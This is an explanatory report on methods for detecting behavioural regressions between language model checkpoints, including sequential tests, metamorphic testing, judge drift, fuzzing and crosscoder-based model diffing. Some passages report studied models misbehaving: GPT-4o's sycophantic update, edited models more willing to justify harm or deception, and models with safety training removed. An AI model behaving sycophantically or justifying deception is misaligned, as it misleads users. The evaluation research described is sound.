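In the 1940s, the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets a developer check the results after every answer. The developer sets out two hypotheses, for example that the checkpoint passes 90% of the time, as it should, or that it passes only 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far. It starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

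Testing stops when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and β the accepted risk of missing a regression, the upper boundary is (1 − β)/α and the lower one is β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, the developer reports a regression when the ratio reaches 18 and accepts the checkpoint when it falls to about 0.105. Five failures in a row would trigger an alarm, and 20 passes in a row would lead to acceptance. The test needs about 54 trials on average if either hypothesis is exactly true, while a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates needs about 100. If the true rate lies between the two hypothesised rates, the sequential test takes longer.

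This version compares the new checkpoint with a fixed standard, so the developer needs an accurate estimate of the old checkpoint's pass rate. It also covers only one comparison, while a team that releases updates every week needs to control errors across the whole sequence of comparisons.

### Testing many behaviours at once

Testing behaviours separately can reveal a loss that an average hides, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 100 unchanged behaviours at the 5% level, about five will appear to have changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

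The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 100 behaviours then needs a p-value below 0.0005 to raise an alarm. Holm's method keeps the same protection but misses fewer real changes. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

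Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Bonferroni flags only the first, because the other three exceed 0.0125. Holm flags the first two, and Benjamini–Hochberg the first three. A developer who will investigate every alarm by hand may prefer Benjamini–Hochberg, but a stricter rule may be preferable if alarms automatically block a release.

A Bonferroni correction limits false alarms across many tests, but it requires more data. With a correction for 100 tests, a 90% chance of detecting the same change requires about 2.2 times as many items per behaviour as a single test. It therefore helps to choose a short list of important behaviours in advance and to use the remaining tests only to find possible regressions, which the developer then tests again on fresh prompts.

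### A test for shifts in behaviour

Many behaviours have no right or wrong answer but can be scored, for example by how toxic a reply is. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) develops a sequential test for such scores. The test needs only the models' outputs and a program that scores each reply from 0 to 1.

The test compares the old model's distribution of scores with the new model's. Its null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the developer chooses. With ε = 0, any change in the distribution counts, while a larger ε allows for small changes that do not matter.

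The procedure resembles a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For every prompt, both models reply and the program scores the replies. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5, trying to make the old model's numbers higher than the new one's. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by:

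(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

If φ gives 0.1 for the old score and −0.1 for the new one, and ε = 0, wealth rises by 20%. When the distributions are within the tolerance, no strategy can make wealth grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false alarm rate, the test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, which would take 17 gains of 20% in a row. The guarantee holds however often the developer checks and whenever testing stops. Richter and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect any change larger than ε, provided the network learns well enough.

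The method was tested on toxicity and translation. Some of the models in the table are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, and Aya is a separate multilingual model.

| Comparison | Tolerance | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and versions with its safety training removed | 0 | 48 per version | Almost 80% for the closest versions, within 2,000 prompts |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral and Gemma, each compared with itself | 0 | 24 per model | Below 5%, within 4,000 prompts |
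| Llama 3 8B and five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | 24 per version | 100%, within 4,000 prompts |
| Llama 3 8B and Aya 8B, translation | 0.0072 | 32 | Nearly all, after 100 prompts |
| Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B, translation | 0.0604 | 10 | None, within 600 prompts |

The versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks are the closest to an accidental regression. Richter and colleagues trained them on tasks such as mathematics, translation and turning data into text, without trying to make them toxic, but average toxicity rose. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic than a model that its makers had tuned to refuse less. The test needed fewer prompts for the versions that had changed most, often only hundreds.

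The false alarm results are encouraging but rest on few runs, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence than this experiment. In 24 runs on each of three models, Richter and colleagues' own test raised one false alarm, a rate of 4.2% for one model and 0% for the other two. The conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which they applied repeatedly as the data came in, raised four, a rate of 8.3% for each of two models.

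The tolerance is harder to defend because it is measured as the largest average difference that the chosen kind of network can find, and few developers could say whether 0.01 is a lot. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring a change they considered harmless, such as different sampling settings or a prompt with worked examples, so the result depends on which change they chose. In the last row of the table, a better prompt raised Llama's translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as Aya's 0.123, so the tolerance was wide and the test found nothing. For some checkpoints, their distance estimates also kept rising as they added data.

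The test flags improvements as well as regressions, so an alarm alone does not show that a model got worse. For example, it almost always flagged Aya 8B, which translated much better than Llama 3 8B. Like an average score, the test can also miss a loss on one topic that is offset by an equal gain on another. Richter and colleagues say it is not designed for very isolated changes, such as those caused by a hidden trigger phrase. A developer has to decide which behaviours and groups of prompts to score, and running several separate tests requires a correction such as Bonferroni's.

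### AgentAssay and its 86% detection rate

Testing costs more when the system is an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a product database to carry out a task in several steps. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software for finding regressions in agents after a change to the model, prompt or tools. Its main result is that a new method detected 86% of behavioural changes where ordinary pass/fail testing detected none.

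AgentAssay runs an agent repeatedly and gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its observed rate is 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it succeeds at the same rate over 200 runs, the lower end of that range rises to just above 85% and the agent passes. AgentAssay can also use Wald's sequential test to reduce the number of runs and Holm's method to correct for testing many scenarios.

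The new method, behavioural fingerprinting, records 14 numbers about each run as well as whether it passed, including measures of the tools used, the number of steps, the length of the output and the cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprint before and after a change. In principle, this can reveal that an agent has started to take a slower route to the right answer, which a pass/fail test would miss.

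The experiment does not show that the method detects regressions. Bhardwaj tested agents built on four models in online shopping, customer support and programming. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so a pass/fail test that raised no alarm gave the correct result. Bhardwaj does not describe any change to the agents between the baseline runs and the runs compared with them. If there was none, the 86% would be a false alarm rate. If the agents differed, the fingerprints may have picked up harmless variation in length or cost. Bhardwaj reports no measured false alarm rate and states that experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation.

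The numbers are also inconsistent. The main table gives detection rates of 86% for fingerprinting and 94% for the complete system, but the text gives 79% to 80% and 98%. In a worked example, a fixed test needs 109 runs and the sequential test averages 34 for an agent that has regressed, but Bhardwaj's formulas give about 190 and 54.

The claimed savings need similar care. The sequential test used 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%, with no variation between repetitions. This would be expected if every run passed, because the likelihood ratio would then fall by the same factor each time and cross the lower boundary after the same number of runs. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more runs. The complete system saved 100% because it analysed stored runs and made no new ones. But Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere that stored runs cannot show whether a new version has regressed,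 since that version has not yet run.

AgentAssay also includes mutation testing, with 12 ways of injecting a fault into an agent:

| Part of the agent | Injected changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder instructions, add irrelevant text, delete an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the tools, make a description misleading |
| Model | Swap in a similar model, swap in an older or weaker one |
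| Context | Cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, reorder the documents |

An agent's output varies even without a mutation, so the tests kill a mutant only if the verdict changes, the pass rate changes by a large and statistically significant amount, or the distribution of some other measure shifts. This definition is useful for any model with variable outputs. However, none of the 12 changes alters a model's weights directly, and only the two model swaps resemble replacing one checkpoint with another. Bhardwaj reports the cost and running time of the mutation experiments but no mutation score, and notes that nobody has tested at scale whether catching these faults predicts catching complex real ones.

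### An apparent loss that matched data did not support

Even a well-chosen statistical test can mislead if the models differ in more than the property under study. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support, using other language models as judges. One measure was advice restraint, which means knowing when to listen instead of offering solutions.

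Advice restraint fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The average over all nine measures fell by only 0.32, so anyone looking only at the average could easily have missed the larger fall. Huang and colleagues checked whether that fall depended on the model that played the user in the test conversations. Advice restraint fell with each of three different models in that role, though the size of the fall was uncertain, ranging from 1.38 to 2.22 points. Repeating the scoring with a single judge would have made the results look more precise than they were, because scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

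Comparing dissimilar models can also produce an apparent loss. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, models that reasoned at length before answering seemed to do worse at emotional support, but they also differed from the other models in training, age and size. The researchers then tested 11 models with reasoning mode on and off. None got significantly worse with it on, and the average score rose by 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. They withdrew the claim that reasoning hurts, though the interval still allows for a small loss.

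## What can a test check when no single answer is right?

The statistical tests described so far need each answer to be marked first. Marking is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard for much of what people ask a language model, because thousands of different replies may be acceptable. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. Comparing the new checkpoint's reply with the old one's does not solve it, since a changed reply may be better, worse or just as good.

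Suppose clinical trial staff ask an assistant when a patient's week-12 visit may take place. The old checkpoint answers "between day 81 and day 87". The new one answers "within three days of day 84", which means the same, but a program that compares the two texts would report a change. If the new checkpoint had answered "within a week of day 84", the texts would differ by about as much, but a patient could turn up on a day the trial's rules forbid.

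### Four ways to judge an answer

A developer can keep frozen reference cases, which are fixed questions stored with the facts a good answer must contain. For the week-12 visit, the stored facts are the earliest day, 81, and the latest, 87, so both correct wordings pass and "within a week" fails. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes collections of such cases, called "golden query sets", to check the factual accuracy of assistants in fields such as healthcare. They work well where an authoritative document settles the facts, but someone has to revise them whenever the document changes.

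A test can check the output against rules instead of a stored answer. If the assistant turns a doctor's note into a database record, a program can check that the date is valid, that the dose is a number of milligrams and that the same number appears in the note. The same checks work on any note, even one nobody has read. But if the note mentions both an old dose of 20 mg and a new one of 50 mg, a record with the wrong dose still passes.

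A metamorphic relation specifies how the output should or should not change when the tester alters the input in a known way. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that catches "Win a free iPhone now" but, after an update, lets through "Win a free smartphone now". Nobody has to label the second message, because it means much the same as the first and should get the same classification. Other relations require the output to change. For example, adding "not" to "The food was good" should change the classification from positive to negative. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that researchers also used the method outside language, combining it with automatic input generation to test how self-driving cars detect obstacles by laser, and found previously unknown faults.

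A relation checks only consistency, so a filter that marks every message as spam would pass the iPhone test. Relations also have exceptions. "Smartphone" can replace "iPhone" in an advertisement for a prize, but not in a question about Apple's warranty.

CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, combines metamorphic relations with ordinary test cases. Testers list the abilities a language model needs, such as handling negation, and write up to three types of test for each. The first type uses simple cases with known answers, the second changes the input in ways that should not affect the answer, and the third changes it in ways that should shift the answer in a known direction.

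Finally, a developer can ask another language model to judge the outputs. To test summaries of a trial's consent form, the developer might tell the judge to give 3 points to a summary that explains the right to withdraw, 1 to one that only hints at it and 0 to one that omits it. The judge can accept any wording, so this approach suits open-ended tasks better than the other three. But judges make mistakes. In Abbassi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini missed most of the faulty programs.

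### From a test corpus to a release decision

Alteron is a tool that uses metamorphic relations to decide whether a new version of a text classifier may replace the current one. It has ten relations. Four are for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), and three are for inference (whether one sentence follows from another). The other three are generic: they add spaces, change capital letters or imitate typing errors, none of which should affect the answer. The process has four steps:

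1. Alteron applies the relations to labelled examples and checks each altered version automatically. It stores the valid pairs as a fixed test corpus and logs the rejected ones.
2. It runs the current version on the corpus and saves a snapshot of its predictions, its confidence and whether it satisfied each relation.
3. It runs the new version on the same corpus. For each relation, it compares the two versions' pass rates, using only examples whose original form both versions classified correctly.
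4. It flags a relation if the pass rate has fallen by more than a set threshold. Depending on the relation's severity, a flag either blocks the release or only gives a warning. If the team accepts the new version, its snapshot becomes the next baseline.

The restriction in the third step separates a loss of consistency from ordinary mistakes on the original examples. But it removes every example that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong in its original form, so a team also has to check the accuracy figures. Replacing the baseline after each release can hide a gradual decline. With a threshold of five points, a pass rate could fall by four points in each of five releases, 20 points in all, without raising an alarm. Keeping the first snapshot as a second baseline would reveal the drop.

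Hossain and colleagues tried Alteron on four versions of a BERT-type classifier. The three updates between versions were retraining on the original task data, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision). Each comparison covered one relation, one dataset and one update. Alteron flagged 16 of the 81 comparisons, and 11 of those flags would have blocked a release. Distillation caused the most flags, and quantisation caused only one.

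Alteron flagged 16 comparisons, all of which used the three generic relations and none the other relations, such as those for negation. Across five datasets and three updates, the generic relations give at most 45 comparisons, so Alteron flagged more than a third of them.

One of the largest falls occurred on MultiNLI, an inference dataset, after the researchers retrained the first version. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 72.6%, but on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same after Alteron added spaces fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. The first version's accuracy was poor for a test with three possible answers, so this update probably changed the model more than another round of fine-tuning usually would.

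Hossain and colleagues call the 16 flags regressions, but the pilot cannot give a detection rate. They neither injected faults nor used updates with documented regressions, so nobody knows how many regressions Alteron missed. The number of flags also depends on the threshold. Alteron did not flag some falls of up to 4.8 points, and a slightly stricter threshold would have produced more flags from the same four models.

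The pilot gives no false alarm rate either. Hossain and colleagues could estimate it by retraining a version with several random seeds and counting how often Alteron flags the differences. They did test whether people could understand the tool's reports, and seven of eight participants correctly identified the relation that had blocked a release.

### When the verdict depends on the settings

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that prepares the inputs, runs the model and calculates the score. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how much a harness can matter in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, using models that learn to predict how a video scene will develop. Each of their tests pairs a physically possible video, such as one where a barrier stops a solid object, with an impossible one, where the object passes through the barrier. The model passes if the possible video scores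 as more plausible.

Their method, TetraState, runs every test under four settings that differ in how much of the video the model uses at a time. It then sorts the test by the number of settings in which the model was right:

| Correct settings | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Consistent pass |
| 3 | Pass that depends on the settings |
| 2 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | Fail that depends on the settings |
| 0 | Consistent fail |

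When the developer changes the model or the harness, a test counts as a regression if the model now passes it under fewer settings.

Huo and colleagues ran all 506 tests in the main part of IntPhys 2, a benchmark of intuitive physics. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano was right under some settings and wrong under others on 277 of them, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 was on 112. A developer who used only one setting would have recorded just a pass or a fail on each of these tests. Some of this variation may come from the input rather than the model, because a short sample of frames can miss the moment when the impossible event happens.

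They then compared three versions of the V-JEPA 2 harness without changing the model's weights. The first contained a real bug, which they had found by reading the code. It included meaningless zeros when averaging the model's errors. Fixing the bug raised accuracy, based on the majority verdict in each test, only from 48.3% to 48.5%. But 11 tests changed category, eight of them between a consistent pass and a consistent fail.

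The other change was deliberate and altered how the harness selects parts of the video for scoring. Accuracy rose from 48.5% (228 of 470 tests) to 51.1% (226 of 442), even though the model got two fewer tests right. The percentage rose because more tests became inconclusive, and the calculation leaves those out. 114 tests regressed and 100 improved. In 43 of the regressions, the majority verdict stayed the same, for example because the model went from passing under all four settings to passing under three, so a list of negative flips based on majority verdicts would have omitted them.

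These results show that a harness can create or hide apparent regressions, but they do not measure how well TetraState finds regressions between checkpoints. The weights never changed, and Huo and colleagues chose both harness changes after seeing their effects. They acknowledge that cases chosen this way do not establish detection power. V-JEPA 2 also did no better than guessing when choosing between the two videos, so a model that can do the task might behave differently.

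A developer comparing fine-tuned language models could apply the same idea by varying the system prompt, the length limit or the available tools. The developer should run both checkpoints under the same version of the harness, and rerun the old one if the harness changes, because its stored results are no longer comparable.

### When the judge changes

A judging model is part of the harness too, and vendors update it like any other model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured how these updates affect judgements of search results. Each judge graded the relevance of passages to a query from 0 to 3. The researchers compared these grades with the ones people had already given the same passages in two public collections, from 2019 and 2020.

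The study covered six model lines: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. A judgement counts as a regression if the older model matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not. The table gives results for a prompt called UMBRELA, which asks for a grade directly. The middle columns show how often the older and newer models matched the human grade.

| Update of the judge | Agreement, 2019 collection | Agreement, 2020 collection | Regressions, both collections |
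|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the regression rates as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but their figures are consistent only if the rates are shares of all judgements. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people at most 60.3% of the time, so getting 28% of those judgements wrong would lower agreement by no more than 17 points, but agreement fell by 20 to 22 points. If 28% of all judgements regressed, GPT-5 Mini got wrong roughly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

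The effect of an update also depends on the judging prompt. A second prompt, EXAM, gives the judge a list of questions for each query. The judge rates how well the passage answers each one, and these ratings determine the relevance grade. The researchers kept the questions the same for all versions in a line.

With EXAM, the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini caused regressions in only 11.5% of judgements, and agreement with people rose on both collections. Part of the difference is that GPT-4o Mini agreed with people less often under EXAM, so it had fewer correct judgements that could regress. EXAM had the opposite effect on the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, raising the regression rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. So a developer cannot assume that a detailed scoring guide will make a judge more stable.

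Some of the smallest rates may include noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash judges three times on the 2019 collection and found that average agreement varied very little, but individual judgements can change while the average stays level. They also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain regressions across the Gemini Flash line. It attributed 31% of those under UMBRELA to overweighting one detail. Under EXAM, it found that the newer model's grade contradicted its own written reasoning in 18% of cases. The researchers agreed with its classifications in a sample of 50, but Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to the line under study.

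Developers need to use the same version of the judge for both checkpoints. Suppose the old checkpoint scored 80 last year and the new one scores 74 today with a newer judge. The fall could come from the checkpoint, the judge or both. If the developer saved the old checkpoint's answers and rescores them with the new judge, and they also get 74, the two checkpoints are equally good by that judge's standard.

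Freezing a judge means keeping its exact version, prompt and settings unchanged, along with the code that reads its grades. This is easier with a model whose weights the developer can store than with one that a vendor may withdraw. If the judge has to change, the developer can run the old and new judges on the same stored answers and check both against a sample that people have graded. This sample is useful even if the judge never changes, because a frozen judge keeps its original errors.

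### Searching for inputs that regressed

The tests so far use inputs selected in advance. Regression fuzzing instead searches for inputs that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. In ordinary software, fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs until it fails. DRFuzz, a tool presented in 2023, applies the idea to successive versions of a neural network.

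DRFuzz applies a series of small alterations to existing inputs, such as photographs. It prioritises the kinds of alteration that have already exposed varied regressions. It discards unrealistic images using the discriminator from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

Comparing two versions during the search matters because an input that fools one version often fools the other. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 10,000 images of handwritten digits altered to mislead a single model. Only 18 of the images made two models give different answers.

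Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DRFuzz with their own tool, DiffGAN, on pairs of separately trained image classifiers. One pair classified handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. The two models disagreed on 82 images in the standard test set, while DRFuzz generated about 1,230 images that they disagreed on in one hour and 4,560 in three. The number of disagreements found depends heavily on how long the search runs, so it does not measure how much worse a new version is.

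Many of these disagreements would not be regressions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to learn which model to trust on which inputs, so they modified DRFuzz to keep every image on which the models disagreed. They examined 1,000 realistic images that DRFuzz generated for the digit pair. The first model alone was right on 28% of them, and the second alone on 48%. On the rest, the models gave different wrong answers. If the second model replaced the first, only the 28% would be regressions.

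Unrealistic images reduce the count further. An image halfway between a 3 and an 8 has no right answer, so a change in the model's answer doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Three evaluators examined samples from two-hour searches without knowing which tool had made each image. At least two of the three accepted 75% to 82% of DRFuzz's digits, but only 58% to 67% of its small colour photographs, even though DRFuzz had already filtered them. DiffGAN, which generates new images instead of altering existing ones, had 80% to 91% of its digits and 71% to 78% of its photographs accepted.

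For the digit pair, a two-hour search with DRFuzz produced about 2,900 images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 remained after they removed duplicates and unrealistic images. If 28% of the remaining images were regressions, as in the sample of 1,000, the search found about 560.

Regression fuzzing also needs an oracle. DRFuzz assumes that an altered image keeps the label of the original. This assumption is a metamorphic relation, and it fails when the image is altered too much. In text, changing a single word can reverse the right answer. The search also stays close to its starting inputs, so it is unlikely to find a regression on a subject that none of them covers.

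## Can a comparison find changes nobody thought to test for?

A fixed collection of tests covers only the behaviours that someone chose to check, and OpenAI's did not include a test for sycophancy before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Adding one afterwards helps catch later sycophantic checkpoints, but not other changes that nobody anticipated. Developers can try more inputs with metamorphic relations and regression fuzzing, but they still have to choose which property to check.

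Model diffing starts from the two checkpoints instead of a list of behaviours. A researcher runs both on a broad collection of text, looks for systematic differences, and only then asks which matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to programmers reading what changed between two versions of a program instead of rereading all the code. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before the release.

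Researchers can compare what the two models write, or they can compare activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text.

### From paired answers to a tested hypothesis

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an automated procedure that needs only the two models' answers. It has six steps:

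1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups, called contexts, that deal with similar subjects.
2. Give every prompt to both models, with the same sampling settings, and store the pairs of answers.
3. For each group, show about 20 pairs to a strong language model (GPT-5), which writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how the two models differ.
4. Show a cheaper model the hypothesis and a single answer to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model.
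5. Repeat the fourth step for many answers, and keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models better than chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows for the number of hypotheses.
6. Have GPT-5 summarise the surviving hypotheses as a short list of themes.

Grouping the prompts makes narrow changes easier to see. Suppose fine-tuning has changed only the answers to tax questions, which make up 3% of the prompts. A random sample of 20 pairs would have a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of containing no tax questions. In a group made up of tax questions, every pair could show the change.

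Pope and colleagues measure how well a hypothesis separates the models by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the old model scores higher than one from the new model. A useless hypothesis has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. With N scored answers, half from each model, the measured AUC of a useless hypothesis typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(3N). If a developer tests 135 hypotheses with a strict Bonferroni correction, an AUC must reach about 0.72 to be statistically significant when N is 80, but only 0.60 when N is 400. Detecting subtle changes therefore takes many more scored answers.

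A hypothesis that passes the test helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. GPT-5 often put several differences into one hypothesis, and a hypothesis with one correct claim about tone might pass even if its two other claims were wrong.

### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the procedure could find a known change by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy told to play a persona, such as a Hindu or someone interested in acquiring power. They ran the whole procedure four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts came from 36 groups, one for each persona, and the researchers counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups about the other personas. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each hypothesis described the persona being played.

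All 144 runs recovered the persona, but on average only 65% of the 35 groups produced a hypothesis that described it. A run counted as a success if even one group's hypothesis matched. If each group had only a 10% chance of a match, and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one match among 35 would still be 1 − 0.9³⁵, or 97%. Although every run succeeded, the share of matching groups varied by persona, from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

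Mistakes by the judge could also inflate the figure for whole runs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted 5% of hypotheses, 83% of runs would count as matches even if no hypothesis were right. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, it agreed with two of the researchers on 83% and 77%, while they agreed with each other on 77%. That agreement is reasonable for a judge but does not rule out a 5% error rate. The 65% figure is less sensitive to occasional mistakes.

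The low rates had two causes. The model seemed to avoid expressing hostility to LGBTQ people or immigrants, so there was little to detect whatever the prompt. Other personas, such as a supporter of gun rights, showed up only when a prompt touched on a related subject, so more varied prompts would help detect them.

The test was also easier than finding an accidental regression. Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up in free text, and the instruction changed the model's answers almost everywhere. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups gave a hypothesis that passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. The real modifications they studied next were much harder to detect.

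### Distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues applied the procedure to three modified models. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model, using step-by-step reasoning that R1 had written. They made the second by changing ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B with a method called ROME. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter.

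The prompts came from three public collections. Persona has 135 groups of statements about values and personality, BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed in three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

| Modification | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
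|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model stayed on the subject and reasoned step by step, as expected. It was also more likely to describe itself as an AI, support human oversight and reject deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these tendencies from R1 along with the reasoning, but did not test this.

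Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One edit taught the model that a man called Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about unrelated subjects, a change that a release test would probably not look for. It also described entertainers as political figures, turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires, and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

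The usual score for the Persona benchmark barely reflected these changes. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's first word, and editing moved it by only 0.015 on average across the 135 groups. For statements about neuroticism it moved by 0.005, but the AUC of the hypothesis was 0.73, because the old model wrote sympathetically about distress while the edited one used clinical, diagnostic terms. The score missed this difference because it measures whether the model agrees with a statement, not how the rest of its answer responds to the person.

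For the model trained to unlearn Harry Potter, the comparison produced no usable hypotheses on the Persona prompts. On the BOLD prompts, it showed that the model more often left sentences unfinished or filled them with vague or wrong details. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, so the prompts did not have to cover the unlearned subject to reveal a side effect. But a developer who had used only Persona would have concluded that nothing had changed.

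Pope and colleagues treat the empty Persona result as evidence that the procedure does not invent differences. The result is encouraging, since 135 hypotheses failed in each of three runs. But the two models differ, so comparing a model with an identical copy would be a cleaner control.

The number of hypotheses that pass is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because the same difference turns up in many groups and the count depends on which model does the scoring. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 hypotheses per collection passed when Qwen3 scored the answers, but only 14 when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did. Still, distillation came out as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest with every scoring model.

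### Sparse features and crosscoders

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because the same one may be high for unrelated topics, such as cakes, court cases and Portuguese verbs. Researchers often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of these numbers, and that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by letting the directions overlap.

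A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate these directions. It learns a large dictionary of them, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few. If a feature is strongest on recipes and oven temperatures, a researcher may label it "baking". To check the label, the researcher can add the feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text (called steering) and see whether the text starts to mention cakes.

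A crosscoder extends the idea to two models. Both models read the same text, giving an activation a from the old model and b from the new one. The crosscoder describes the pair with one set of feature strengths z, but has a separate direction for each feature in each model:

a ≈ z₁d₁(old) + z₂d₂(old) + …

b ≈ z₁d₁(new) + z₂d₂(new) + …

Training adjusts the directions to make both approximations as close as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Because the features have the same numbering in both models, a researcher can compare them one by one. The usual measure is the length of a feature's direction in the new model divided by the sum of its lengths in both models. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added it, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

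Crosscoders tend to miss small changes. A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both, so training favours shared features over those specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this recovered more of the 102 but usually produced more false positives. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false lead.

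The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature that appears new after fine-tuning may be an old one whose direction has rotated, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish the two. Even a new feature may not affect the model's output, so steering is an important check.

### What MNEME's accuracy measures

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a crosscoder to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and unlearning. The method trains the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, without using the fine-tuning data. It then identifies features that became stronger or weaker, and a language model describes each one from the passages where it is most active. These descriptions are then reduced to short labels such as "religion".

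The "up to 95% accuracy in predicting side effects" reported in the paper's summary measures how well MNEME's labels match the subjects on which a known benchmark got worse, or how well its list of strengthened features matches a list of harmful ones. It is not the share of regressions that MNEME finds. The detailed results also differ from the summary, with figures as high as 98%.

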